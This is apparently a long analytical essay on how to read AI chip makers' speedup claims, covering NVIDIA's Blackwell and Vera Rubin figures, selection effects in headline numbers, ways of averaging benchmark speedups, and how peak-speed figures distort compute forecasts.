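Every system has a maximum speed per user for a given model and software. As an operator approaches that limit, the batch shrinks and total output falls toward that of a single user. A faster system can still run a large batch at the same speed, so the ratio of the two systems' total outputs can become very large.

For example, suppose the imaginary 80 GB chip from earlier sections has a successor that is identical except that it has twice the memory bandwidth. With its memory full, the successor serves 20 users at 87.5 tokens per second each, for a total of 1,750.

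| Minimum tokens/s per user | Old chip: users | Old chip: total tokens/s | New chip: total tokens/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 875 | 1,750 | 2x |
| 46 | 12 | 553 | 1,750 | 3.2x |
| 48 | 5 | 241 | 1,750 | 7.2x |
| 49.5 | 1 | 50 | 1,750 | 35x |
| 51 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | no limit |

Raising the required speed by less than a quarter can therefore change the speedup from a chip with exactly twice the bandwidth from 2x to 35x. The 35x is a real benefit to an operator who has to deliver 49.5 tokens per second. But few operators would have chosen the old chip for that service, so few can replace 35 old chips with one new one.

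The same pattern probably explains part of the 98x figure for Blackwell, since the ratio kept rising with speed although the chips stayed the same. The warning sign is a low absolute output for the baseline, as with the GB300's 8-bit results.

The limit also depends on software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, a program that keeps one continuous routine running on the GPU instead of starting thousands of small ones. Starting and stopping those routines takes little time compared with processing a large batch, but it takes up most of the time when there is only one user. On the model GLM-5, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user on a server with eight B200s. The previous record on the same test was 181, on the newer GB300 NVL72.

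Before TileRT appeared, the B200 had no result at 250 tokens per second per user, so anyone comparing a new chip with it at that speed could have called the speedup unlimited. TileRT gave the B200 a result at that speed, but TileRT's throughput is low because it serves only one request at a time. At 340 tokens per second per user, it produced 160 tokens per second per chip, including the prompt's tokens, while the GB300 produced 240 per chip at 154 tokens per second per user.

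### Vera Rubin's 10x per megawatt

NVIDIA projected up to 10x higher throughput per megawatt for Rubin. On July 21, 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave announced the first measured results, a 10x gain. It ran DeepSeek R1 on the Vera Rubin NVL72 and the GB200 NVL72, with 4-bit numbers and all the main software optimizations on both.

CoreWeave wrote "up to 10x" in the caption under its chart but left "up to" out of its headline. NVIDIA also omitted it, reporting a "10x improvement in tokens per second per megawatt" over Blackwell. CoreWeave also wrote that a cybersecurity company expected 10x better performance per watt when looking for threats. That company would get 10x only if its workload matched the best point on the chart and its existing system performed like CoreWeave's baseline.

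Ibarra and colleagues found that the 10x applied at about 150 tokens per second per user, and that the GB200 results dated from 2025. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with InferenceX results from July 2026:

| Tokens/s per user | Rubin / GB200 of 2025, per megawatt | Rubin / GB300 of July 2026, per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 3x | about 2x |
| 100 | not stated | about 2x |
| 150 | about 10x | between 2x and 4x |
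| 200 | about 6x | about 4x |
| 300 | not stated | 5.4x |
| 350 | not stated | GB300 can't reach this speed |

The GB300's range at a speed of 150 is interpolated from the points on either side. The 5.4x at 300 is another ratio taken near the limit of the GB300's speed range. Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at that speed, so the GB300 must have produced only about 18,000.

Ibarra and colleagues write in their introduction that Rubin delivers 5.4x the performance per megawatt of the GB200 "today". Later in the article, they give 5.4x as Rubin's advantage over the GB300 and explain that the GB200 can't reach 300 tokens per second, so the correct baseline for the figure is the GB300.

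Rubin's 2x lead at ordinary speeds is about what its specifications suggest. It has 2.8 times the GB300's memory bandwidth and uses about 1.4 times as much power per chip, so it has about twice the bandwidth per watt. The power ratio follows from the article's figures, because the gains per dollar and per megawatt come from the same throughput. At 300 tokens per second, Rubin gives 5x the output per dollar and costs $3.57 per chip-hour, against $2.36 for the GB300, so its output per chip is about 7.6x the GB300's. Dividing that by the 5.4x gain per megawatt gives a power ratio of about 1.4.

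Measuring per megawatt doesn't always show a larger gain for a new chip than measuring per chip. At 150 tokens per second, the same method converts a 10x gain per megawatt over the 2025 GB200 into a gain of about 15x per chip.

Much of the published 10x gain came from old software on the baseline system. Compared with the GB200 as of July 2026, Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token at up to 100 tokens per second per user and 3 times cheaper at 200. In throughput per megawatt, these gains are about 1.9x and 3.7x, which suggests roughly 3x at 150 tokens per second. The baseline's age would then account for the remaining factor of about 3 in the 10x. At 200 tokens per second, it accounts for a factor of only about 1.6 in CoreWeave's 6x gain.

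CoreWeave has a reasonable defence for using the old results. Rubin was also running early software, so comparing each system in its first months shows what the hardware offers at the same stage. Ibarra and colleagues partly accept this and expect Rubin to improve a lot. The comparison helps predict how well Rubin might eventually perform. But a buyer in July 2026 could choose a GB200 or GB300 with current software, so they needed the smaller figures.

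Other settings didn't clearly favour Rubin. DeepSeek R1 is an older model, and Ibarra and colleagues think larger models would benefit more from Rubin's memory. The prompts were 8,000 tokens long, far shorter than a coding agent's. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack. The chart counted only output tokens but included the power of the chips that process prompts. InferenceX normally leaves those chips out when it counts output tokens, so Ibarra and colleagues had to convert their own results before comparing them.

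### Thirty times on agent workloads

A month later, NVIDIA tripled the claim. Koparkar reported up to 30x higher throughput per megawatt than the GB300 and up to 35x lower cost per token, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and AgentX's recorded coding sessions. NVIDIA listed the operating point as 160 tokens per second per user. It said it had produced the results itself and that SemiAnalysis had yet to review them.

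This comparison used a newer baseline, the GB300, but at a point near its top speed. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*, Blackwell's highest speed in these tests was below 180 tokens per second per user, while Rubin reached about 280. The comparison was made at 160, within about 11% of the GB300's limit. Rubin's specifications suggest a gain of only about 2x per megawatt, so the remaining factor of 15 must come from software, the workload and the choice of speed. NVIDIA's announcements don't separate these effects.

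The workload probably increased Rubin's lead. In MLPerf Endpoints, a similar benchmark, the median context (the text the model has to take into account) rises from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th (NVIDIA, 2026). Longer contexts need larger caches, which favour a chip with high memory bandwidth, but 2.8 times the bandwidth can't produce a 30x gain by itself.

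The cost claim is also hard to reconcile with the power claim. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin's advantage per dollar is slightly smaller than its advantage per megawatt, so a 30x advantage per megawatt should correspond to about 28x lower cost. For NVIDIA's 35x figure to hold, Rubin would have to be cheaper than SemiAnalysis assumes, or the figure would have to be for a different operating point.

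Interactivity figures also depend on when timing starts. NVIDIA distinguishes standard interactivity, which is timed from the first token, from end-to-end interactivity, which includes the wait before it. Suppose an answer has 413 tokens, the median that Quilici and colleagues found for this model, and arrives at 160 tokens per second after a wait of two seconds (an invented figure). The full answer takes 4.6 seconds, so the end-to-end speed is only 90 tokens per second. Two systems with equal standard interactivity can therefore feel quite different to a user. Quilici and colleagues noticed that some NVIDIA configurations increased standard interactivity but lengthened the initial wait.

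Later results under outside rules are all well below 30x per megawatt:

| Test | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX, as reported by vLLM | GB200 | 7.8x per chip, or about 5x per megawatt |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3, provisional | GB300 | 11x per kilowatt |
| MLPerf Endpoints, three models, provisional | GB300 | 5x to 10x per kilowatt |
| MLPerf Inference, September 2026 | GB300 | just under 2x with 72 chips |
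| MLPerf Training, November 2026 | GB300 | 1.4x to 2x per chip |

The conversion to 5x per megawatt again uses the power implied by Ibarra and colleagues' figures. None of these tests repeats NVIDIA's exact setup, so they don't disprove the 30x claim, but they suggest that a buyer should treat it as a result for one model at one demanding speed. The 11x on Kimi K3 may also come from near the limit of the GB300 system's operating range, since that system was handling only one request per chip. Training, where no user is waiting and batches stay large, shows the smallest gains.

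### When nobody has tuned the baseline

NVIDIA published three gains for the GB300 over the H200, an improved H100 with more memory, alongside the Rubin results. All are in throughput per megawatt:

- up to 40x on DeepSeek R1, with fixed prompt and answer lengths;
- up to 15x on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with AgentX;
- up to 80x on Kimi K3, with AgentX.

NVIDIA reported up to 20x more simultaneous agents per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf. The two results for that model are fairly close, although different firms designed the tests. Results differ much more between models.

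Kimi K3 is the largest of the three, with 2.8 trillion weights. It doesn't fit in one B200 server, and the H200 has less memory, so several H200 servers have to share the model over slow links. Sixteen A100s would have had the same problem with Megatron in 2022. The H200 also lacked suitable software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, needs specially written programs to run this model quickly, and nobody had written them. DeepSeek R1 had run well on Hopper because engineers had spent years on it.

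A test can use the latest software on both chips and still understate what the old chip could do, if nobody has tuned that software to run the tested model on it. A reader therefore needs to know whether this tuning has been done, as well as the software's date. Manufacturers have less reason to do it once they want customers to buy the new chip. Owners of H200s will still get the slow result, at least until somebody writes the missing software.

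### What recurs, and in which direction the claims are wrong

The same few factors account for most of the gap between the headlines and the chips' specifications:

| Claim | Main factors besides the chip | Later or corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| H100 / A100, 30x | Links, memory capacity, 8-bit numbers, perhaps more chips | 11x to 35x in reconstructions; 1.6x to 3.2x for a model that fits on one chip |
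| MI300X / H100, 1.4x, and NVIDIA's reply of 2x for the H100 | Software, number format, batch size | MI300X ahead by 1.3x to 2.1x in AMD's retests |
| Blackwell / H100, 30x | Links, 4-bit numbers, speed per user | about 15x at 40 tokens/s per user, 55x at 75, 98x at 116 |
| Rubin / GB200, 10x per megawatt | Baseline from 2025, speed per user | about 2x to 4x over GB300 up to 200 tokens/s per user |
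| Rubin / GB300, 30x per megawatt | Speed near the baseline's limit, workload | 5x to 11x per kilowatt on other agent tests |

The largest speedups occur when the old system has to split the model across slow links or run at speeds it can barely reach. A larger model often creates both problems. Changing the number format usually contributes a factor of 1.5 to 2, and more at high speeds. Software has contributed up to about 3x.

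These factors don't always favour the manufacturer. NVIDIA's 2024 projection for Blackwell was too low at high speeds, and its engineers had no finished system to tune when they made it. CoreWeave's Rubin results came from a pre-production rack with early software, so Rubin's lead over the same baseline may grow. AMD understated the MI300X's performance at launch, since AMD's own software raised the chip's lead over an H100 running vLLM from 1.4x to 2.1x within weeks.

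A buyer can't correct manufacturers' headline claims by dividing them all by the same number. Rubin's claimed 10x gain has to be divided by five to get its gain over a GB300 at 100 tokens per second per user. Blackwell's claimed 30x gain has to be nearly doubled to get its gain over an H100 at 75 tokens per second per user, and halved to get the gain at 40.

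## What a manufacturer's choice of figures reveals

A manufacturer that tests a new chip on ten workloads gets ten speedups and will usually put the largest in the headline. In MLPerf's September 2026 inference round, AMD beat NVIDIA's GB200 on Llama 2 70B, while NVIDIA's GB300 led on gpt-oss 120B with both 8 and 72 chips, as HardverFokusz.hu reported. Both companies could truthfully announce a win. Readers should therefore treat a single figure as the best of several and try to estimate how much lower the others are.

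### How far the best result exceeds the typical one

Speedups are ratios, so it is easiest to work with their logarithms. Suppose the natural logarithms of ten speedups are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. About two thirds of the workloads then fall within a factor of 1.5 of the typical speedup. On average, the largest of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

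largest / typical ≈ exp(0.4 × 1.54) = 1.85

If the chip typically doubles a program's speed, the headline will be about 3.7x, even though every test was fair. The factor grows slowly with the number of workloads and quickly with their spread:

| Workloads tested | Standard deviation 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.85 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

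The factor is smaller when speedups on different workloads are correlated. Fast memory, for example, speeds up many workloads at once, which raises the typical result as much as the best one. If every pair of log speedups has correlation ρ, their standard deviation around the shared gain is 0.4 × √(1 − ρ). For ten workloads, the factor falls from 1.85 to 1.55 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.21 at 0.9.

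A manufacturer that tests five models at six levels of interactivity, and can express each result per chip, per megawatt or per dollar, has 90 figures to choose from. But they offer much less choice than 90 independent figures would, because the three versions of each result come from the same throughput measurement and neighbouring levels of interactivity give similar results.

In NVIDIA's seven MLPerf Training comparisons of Vera Rubin with the GB300, the logarithms of the speedups have a standard deviation of only 0.11, which excludes any gain common to all seven. The formula therefore predicts that the best of the seven will be 1.16 times the typical result. It was actually 1.25 times the typical result (1.94x against 1.55x).

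Inference results vary much more. Published figures for Vera Rubin's gain over the GB300 per unit of power include about 2x, 4x and 5.4x at 100, 200 and 300 tokens per second per user, 11x on Kimi K3, and NVIDIA's own 30x. The standard deviation of their natural logarithms is about 1.0. With that much spread, the best of ten results would be nearly five times the typical one. This estimate is rough because it rests on five figures from different tests, but a headline inference figure clearly needs a larger discount than a training one.

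If the tests are noisy, picking the best result also favors lucky ones. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes the same effect in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Bidders for an oil field may all make unbiased estimates of its value, but the one who wins has probably overestimated it.

### What "up to" means

A claim of "up to 2x" is true even if one workload ran twice as fast and the others gained nothing. The figure is an upper bound on the results of the manufacturer's tests, so it can't serve as an average. Results outside those tests can be higher, as Blackwell's later gains of more than 30x showed.

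The qualifier also tends to get lost, as it did with CoreWeave's 10x. The title of Koparkar's August article has "up to 30x" more work per watt, but the line below it has "30x higher throughput per megawatt". In *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, Rojas (2026) was more careful, naming DeepSeek-V3 as the source of the 2x in training. NVIDIA's figure for scaling efficiency, about 97% from 256 to 1,024 chips, also comes from DeepSeek-V3, so a buyer can't assume that the other six tests scale as well.

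"At least" would be more useful to buyers. NVIDIA's training results would have supported "at least 1.4x on every test".

A manufacturer that publishes several figures reveals more than one that publishes only its maximum. Milgrom considers a salesman who has N facts about a product and a customer who has time for only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the customer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a slide shows speedups of 3.0x, 2.4x and 2.1x, and the reader knows that the company tested ten workloads. The other seven speedups are then at most 2.1x. If the logarithms of the speedups are normally distributed, the best and third-best of ten lie on average 1.54 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. The gap between 3.0x and 2.1x then implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the natural logarithm and a typical speedup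 of about 1.6x. An estimate from three numbers is unreliable, but it's better than assuming that 3.0x is typical.

### When silence is bad news

Sometimes the manufacturer publishes nothing at all about a test. Milgrom and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out when buyers should take this as a bad sign. Their argument needs five premises:

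- The seller knows the product's quality, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- The seller can disclose the quality, and buyers can verify it, at no cost.
- The seller may be vague or silent but can't lie, for example because of laws against fraud.
- The seller gains whenever buyers think better of the product.
- Buyers understand all this and ask why the seller chose to disclose what it did.

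Suppose a new chip's true speedup is equally likely to be 1x, 2x, 3x or 4x. If buyers assumed that a seller who published no speedup had an average chip, they would expect 2.5x. A seller with a 3x or 4x chip would then do better by proving its speedup. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has a 1x or 2x chip and expect 1.5x. A seller with a 2x chip then gains from proving it too, so only a seller with a 1x chip has no reason to disclose. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent seller has a 1x chip, and every seller with a faster chip will disclose its speedup.

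Grossman gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The argument works even for a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with. By the same logic, a buyer should read "up to 2x" as 2x on one workload and little or no gain on the others.

### Chip makers that stay away

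In the November training round, NVIDIA was the only company with results on every test, according to Koparkar. By Grossman's argument, buyers should assume that NVIDIA's rivals would have done badly on the tests they skipped, but the evidence for this is mixed.

AMD was absent from the DeepSeek R1 test in April 2026 but led it by September, so its absence may well have reflected weak software but did not show that the chip was weak. Google's absence from the April round was also a poor guide to Ironwood, given the chip's later results. Intel, by contrast, entered a graphics card and an ordinary server processor in September against clusters of hundreds of AI chips. This fits the theory that a seller with a modest product still gains by showing it isn't the worst.

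Companies seldom explain why they skip a test, but several of the premises plainly fail for chips.

If disclosure costs money, the chain of reasoning stops early. Suppose a seller earns $10 million more for each extra 1x of performance that buyers expect, and entering a benchmark costs $8 million. Once buyers expect 1.5x from silent sellers, proving 2x earns only $5 million more, which doesn't cover the cost of entry. The seller of a 2x chip therefore stays silent, as does the seller of a 1x chip.

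AMD's entries in June still used at most eight GPUs, as Schilling reported in *MLPerf Training v6.0*. A week of tuning and testing on 8,192 chips costs about $3.2 million at the $2.36 per chip-hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for a GB300. That could explain why AMD didn't match NVIDIA's largest entry, but not why it stopped at eight GPUs, since a week on 64 chips would cost about $25,000 at the same rate. The lack of even a medium-sized entry is some evidence that AMD's training software wasn't ready for larger groups.

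Tuning a model for a benchmark takes engineers away from customers' models, so a small company may skip a test that its chip would have won.

**Secrecy.** MLPerf entrants hand their code to competitors for review, which a company with unusual software may want to avoid.

A company that makes chips mainly for its own data centers has few outside buyers to persuade. The first outside inference results for Google's Ironwood chip came out while Google was preparing its software for external customers.

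Buyers' awareness can also affect what a manufacturer discloses. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) modelled a monopolist whose product might have a certain drawback. The more customers who don't know of this possibility, the less likely the firm is to disclose the drawback. Similarly, a chip buyer who has never heard of structured sparsity won't wonder why a slide doesn't mention it.

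Another limit, which Milgrom points out, is that his basic model assumes the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. But a chip buyer rarely knows how many tests a manufacturer ran privately.

A missing result is therefore weaker evidence that a chip would have lost a test when manufacturers often skip the test for other reasons. Suppose a buyer thinks a chip has an even chance of losing. If manufacturers skip the test for 90% of chips that would lose and 60% of chips that would win, a missing result should raise the buyer's estimate of the chance of losing from 50% to 60%. If they skip it for only 10% of chips that would win, the estimate should rise to 90%.

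A missing baseline is more suspicious than a missing MLPerf entry, because the manufacturer needed the baseline's speed to calculate the speedup and could easily have printed it. The omission may still be careless, since many of the scientists in Hoefler and Belli's sample, who had no chip to sell, also left this figure out.

A seller who can't prove quality cheaply can guarantee a result instead. Grossman shows that a full warranty serves the same purpose as disclosure, as long as the outcome depends only on the product. A chip's speed also depends on the customer's program, so a manufacturer would have to guarantee a stated throughput in a stated configuration.

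### Averaging speedups

When a manufacturer does publish all its results, a reader may want a single average. The obvious method can make each of two chips look faster than the other. The running times below come from Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*:

| | Chip A | Chip B | B's speedup over A | A's speedup over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 0.1x | 10x |
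| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10x | 0.1x |
| Arithmetic mean of speedups | | | 5.05x | 5.05x |
| Geometric mean of speedups | | | 1x | 1x |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 9.1x | 0.11x |

If one chip is ten times faster than another on one benchmark and ten times slower on a second, the arithmetic mean of its speedups is 5.05. Swapping the baseline gives the other chip the same mean, so whichever chip is the baseline appears to be about five times slower. This happens because, compared with equal speed, a tenfold gain adds 9 to the sum and a tenfold loss subtracts only 0.9. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gets the same result and recommends the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speedups, which Fleming and Wallace had argued for in 1986. With the geometric mean, a doubling and a halving cancel out, and the ranking is the same whichever chip is the baseline.

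Smith replied that the geometric mean is "consistently wrong", because what matters is how long the work takes. In the table, it rates the chips equal although B finishes the two programs together nine times as fast. He also used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, in which the geometric mean rated one of three processors fastest although it had the longest weighted running time over two programs. Smith recommends adding up the times before calculating the ratio. For rates such as operations per second, the equivalent is the harmonic mean, which is total work divided by total time when each program does the same amount of work.

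The dispute over which mean to use has lasted for 40 years. Eeckhout argued for harmonic means again in 2024. Nematallah replies in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) that this assumes someone runs the benchmarks one after another and cares about the total time. In one standard suite, one program takes 503 seconds and another takes 113 on the same machine, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. If equal percentage gains matter equally on every program, the geometric mean is right.

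I think both sides are right about different readers. A buyer who knows their own mix of work should use

overall speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

where s is the speedup on each kind of work and w is its share of the time on the old chip. A company that spends 80% of its chip time on work that gains 1.4x and 20% on work that gains 1.94x speeds up by 1.48x overall. Someone with no particular mix in mind should use the geometric mean.

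The choice of mean hardly matters when results are similar. For NVIDIA's seven training results, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.56x, 1.55x and 1.55x. For the five Vera Rubin figures per unit of power, they are 10.5x, 6.8x and 4.7x, so a manufacturer could more than double the average by using the arithmetic mean instead of the harmonic. The choice can also change which system ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how much AI agents can speed up programs. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean, at 2.13x, but GPT-6 Astra leads on the main score, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean.

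A reader also cannot safely average a few results that the manufacturer calls typical. *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of bad practices in computer testing, warns that no subset of a benchmark suite is representative and that such results are probably cherry-picked.

### Weighing a claim against other evidence

A chip's specifications provide evidence about its speed in addition to the manufacturer's claim. Suppose a new chip has twice the memory bandwidth and four times the peak speed of the old one. Under the roofline model, its speedup is then between 2x and 4x. A reasonable starting estimate is the geometric mean, 2.8x, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in the natural logarithm, which puts 2x and 4x each one standard deviation away.

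The manufacturer then announces "up to 10x". If this is the best of ten workloads with a spread of 0.4, the typical speedup it implies is 10 / 1.85 = 5.4x. The reader averages the logarithms of 2.8 and 5.4, weighting each by one over its squared standard deviation. How much the claim counts depends on how accurate the seller's earlier claims turned out to be after the same correction:

| Typical error in the seller's past claims | Standard deviation | Combined estimate |
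|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 0.25 | 4.3x |
| Factor of 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.5x |
| Factor of 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.0x |

If the seller's past claims were consistently too high even after the correction, the reader should first shift the 5.4x downward. If some were too high and others too low, a shift won't help, and the reader should use a larger standard deviation. NVIDIA's 30x and 10x claims mostly support a larger standard deviation, since the same 30x was too low at one speed per user and too high at another. With only two or three past claims to check, a standard deviation below 0.5 is hard to justify for any manufacturer.

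The starting estimate can also understate the uncertainty. If the old system has to split a large model across slow links, single-chip specifications predict performance poorly, and a standard deviation of 1.0 is more realistic. The same claim from a moderately accurate seller then raises the estimate to about 4.7x.

### Discounts and honest sellers

One objection to discounting manufacturers' claims is that it penalizes honest companies and would soon lead them to exaggerate. If readers halve every claimed speedup, a company that publishes its typical speedup of 2x gets credit for no gain, while one that publishes its best result of 4x gets credit for 2x.

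This is a good argument against a fixed discount, but the correction for selection should depend on how much the company left out. If NVIDIA had published only "up to 2x" for its seven training tests, a reader who assumed a spread of 0.4 would have estimated a typical speedup of about 1.2x. NVIDIA published all seven, so the reader can calculate 1.55x and needs no discount for selection. The company gained by disclosing, as Grossman's argument implies.

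A company that has one honest figure but can't show that it is typical will still lose out. It can avoid this by committing to a workload before it runs the test, as AMD does for its "typical attained FLOPs", so that the published figure is the only one it could have shown.

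## Compute forecasts built on manufacturers' figures

Forecasts of AI compute start from the same peak speeds that appear on data sheets. Forecasters use these figures in two ways. To estimate how much computation a company or country can do, they calculate

total operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

To estimate how much computing power a future budget will buy, forecasters divide peak speed by price, measure how fast that ratio has grown, and assume the growth will continue. An error in peak speed affects both calculations, but it distorts some forecasts far more than others.

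### Two older forecasts

In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much computation went into training AI models. When a model's developers hadn't reported the number of operations in a training run, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of 33%. They concluded that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 300,000-fold.

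The assumption of 33% utilisation was crude, but it hardly affected the conclusion. Growth of 300,000x is about 18 doublings. If utilisation had fallen from 50% to 20% over the period, the estimate would overstate growth by 2.5x, or 1.3 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 3.4.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on biological anchors (2020), a forecast of when AI might transform the economy, relied partly on the second method. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which means that a dollar buys 32% more each year. At that pace an error matters much more, because

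error in years = log(error factor) / log(annual growth factor)

An error of 2.5x is worth about four and a half months on OpenAI's trend and 3.3 years on Cotra's.

### One chip in three units

Before adding up different chips, a forecaster has to convert them to a common unit. You et al. use H100-equivalents, which are based on peak 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI uses TPP (peak speed multiplied by bit width) in its study of performance per dollar. Both units are calculated from data sheet figures.

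The choice of unit can triple a chip's weight in a forecast. The table compares Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, with the H100. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second without sparsity.

| Unit | Blackwell Ultra | H100 | Blackwell Ultra in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 5,000 | 1,979 | 2.5 |
| TPP, using each chip's best format | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 3.8 |
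| Highest peak, whatever the format | 15,000 (4-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 7.6 |

The H100's figure matches SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, which lists no 4-bit speed for that chip. The 15,000 for Blackwell Ultra agrees with Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which lists a GB300 rack of 72 chips at 1,080 petaflops in 4-bit numbers, or 15 per chip. But NVIDIA also sells Blackwell Ultra in eight-chip servers as the B300, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists at 13,500. A B300 therefore counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP and 6.8 by highest peak. A forecaster who knows only that a company bought "Blackwell Ultra" is uncertain of the chips' peak speed by about 10%, before considering utilisation.

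On many chips, the TPP is about the same in every format, because halving the number of bits doubles the peak. But Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, so its TPP is 60,000 in 4-bit and 40,000 in 8-bit. The larger score is fair for a model that works well in 4 bits, but it overstates the chip's performance by half for a model that needs 8.

The number of chips is usually an estimate too. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so You and colleagues divide its estimated revenue from each chip by an estimated price. They put the MI300X's price at $10,000 to $15,000, and the same revenue means 50% more chips at the lowest price than at the highest. For Amazon's Trainium2, they estimate a total of 2 to 3 million chips by assuming that two large data centers, with about 1.3 million between them, hold roughly half. Errors this large can easily exceed any error in the published peak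 performance.

### The trend in performance per dollar

Epoch AI combined its sales estimates with prices to calculate how much performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Each sum covers 24 types of chip, so chips that account for more of the quarter's spending count for more. The result rose from about 560 billion to about 1,400 billion bit-operations per second per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI fitted a steady growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

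Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending. The three years of data thus contain one big change of generation, so the fitted growth rate depends on when that change falls. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is 40% a year.

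The growth estimate also depends on the number format used to measure performance. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100. Dividing the GB300's 4-bit TPP by the P100's TPP gives 177 to 200, depending on the version of the P100, while using the 8-bit TPP gives at most 134, so Epoch AI must have used the 4-bit figure. Switching to the 8-bit figure lowers the GB300's performance by a third and leaves the other chips almost unchanged. Repeating the fit on Epoch AI's published quarterly figures with this one change gives growth of 40% a year instead of 49%.

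That difference compounds:

| Annual growth | Basis | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 4.7x |
| 40% | GB300 counted in 8-bit numbers | 5.4x |
| 49% | Epoch AI's central estimate | 7.3x |
| 66% | Top of Epoch AI's interval | 12.6x |

A forecaster who assumes 37% a year, near the bottom of the interval, expects a dollar to buy 4.8 times as much after five years. At 49%, it would buy 7.3 times as much. The interval comes from resampling the 12 quarters, so it reflects the scatter around the trend but not errors in the peaks and prices, or the possibility that the next generation will bring a smaller gain.

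Epoch AI gives two main caveats. First, it uses peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. Second, its prices for NVIDIA's chips include NVIDIA's profit, but Google and Amazon design their own chips, so for those it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 gives 4.4 times.

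The price problem has little effect on the overall trend. In the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance. Doubling both prices would lower that quarter's average by about 5%. Some of this would cancel in the growth rate, since Google's earlier chips have the same advantage in the early quarters. The problem would grow if Google's share of sales rose. Google recently began selling TPUs directly to outside customers, at prices that aren't in the data yet.

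### Constant errors and drifting errors

Overstated performance figures distort a growth rate only if the ratio of the published figure to the true one changes over time. If published figures are always twice the true ones, the error cancels when the forecaster divides the last year's figure by the first year's. If the ratio rises from 2 to 3 over the period, the calculated growth factor is 1.5 times the true one.

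| | True value | Always 2x too high | Overstatement grows from 2x to 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Five years later | 5.4 | 10.8 | 16.1 |
| Growth per year | 40% | 40% | 52% |

Low utilisation does not distort a growth forecast as long as it stays constant. If chips have always run at 40% of their peak, peak speed and achieved speed have grown at the same rate. If utilisation falls, a forecast based on peak speed will be too high. When NVIDIA moved its training of Llama 3.1 405B from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, peak speed rose 3x but achieved speed rose only 1.9x. A forecaster who followed the peak would have overstated the gain by a factor of 1.6 in one generation.

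Number formats are the most likely source of drift, because manufacturers keep introducing narrower ones. A series that uses each chip's highest peak figure moves from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and each move at least doubles the figure, on top of any speedup within a fixed format. Formats can't get much narrower than 4 bits, so a forecaster who extends such a trend is assuming gains that chip designers have mostly used up.

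Similarly, in comparisons between countries, an error cancels if it is equally large on both sides. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the US advantage over China in AI compute at 21x to 49x, depending on the number format. For the same chips, changing the format changes the ratio by a factor of 2.3. A 4-bit count favours the United States because NVIDIA's recent chips have gained most in that format, while You and colleagues' figures for Huawei's Ascend 910 chips stop at 8 bits. If AI companies do most of their work in 8-bit numbers, the 4-bit ratio exaggerates the American lead. Both ratios are also reliable only if American and Chinese chips come equally close to their peak performance.

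### From operations to tokens

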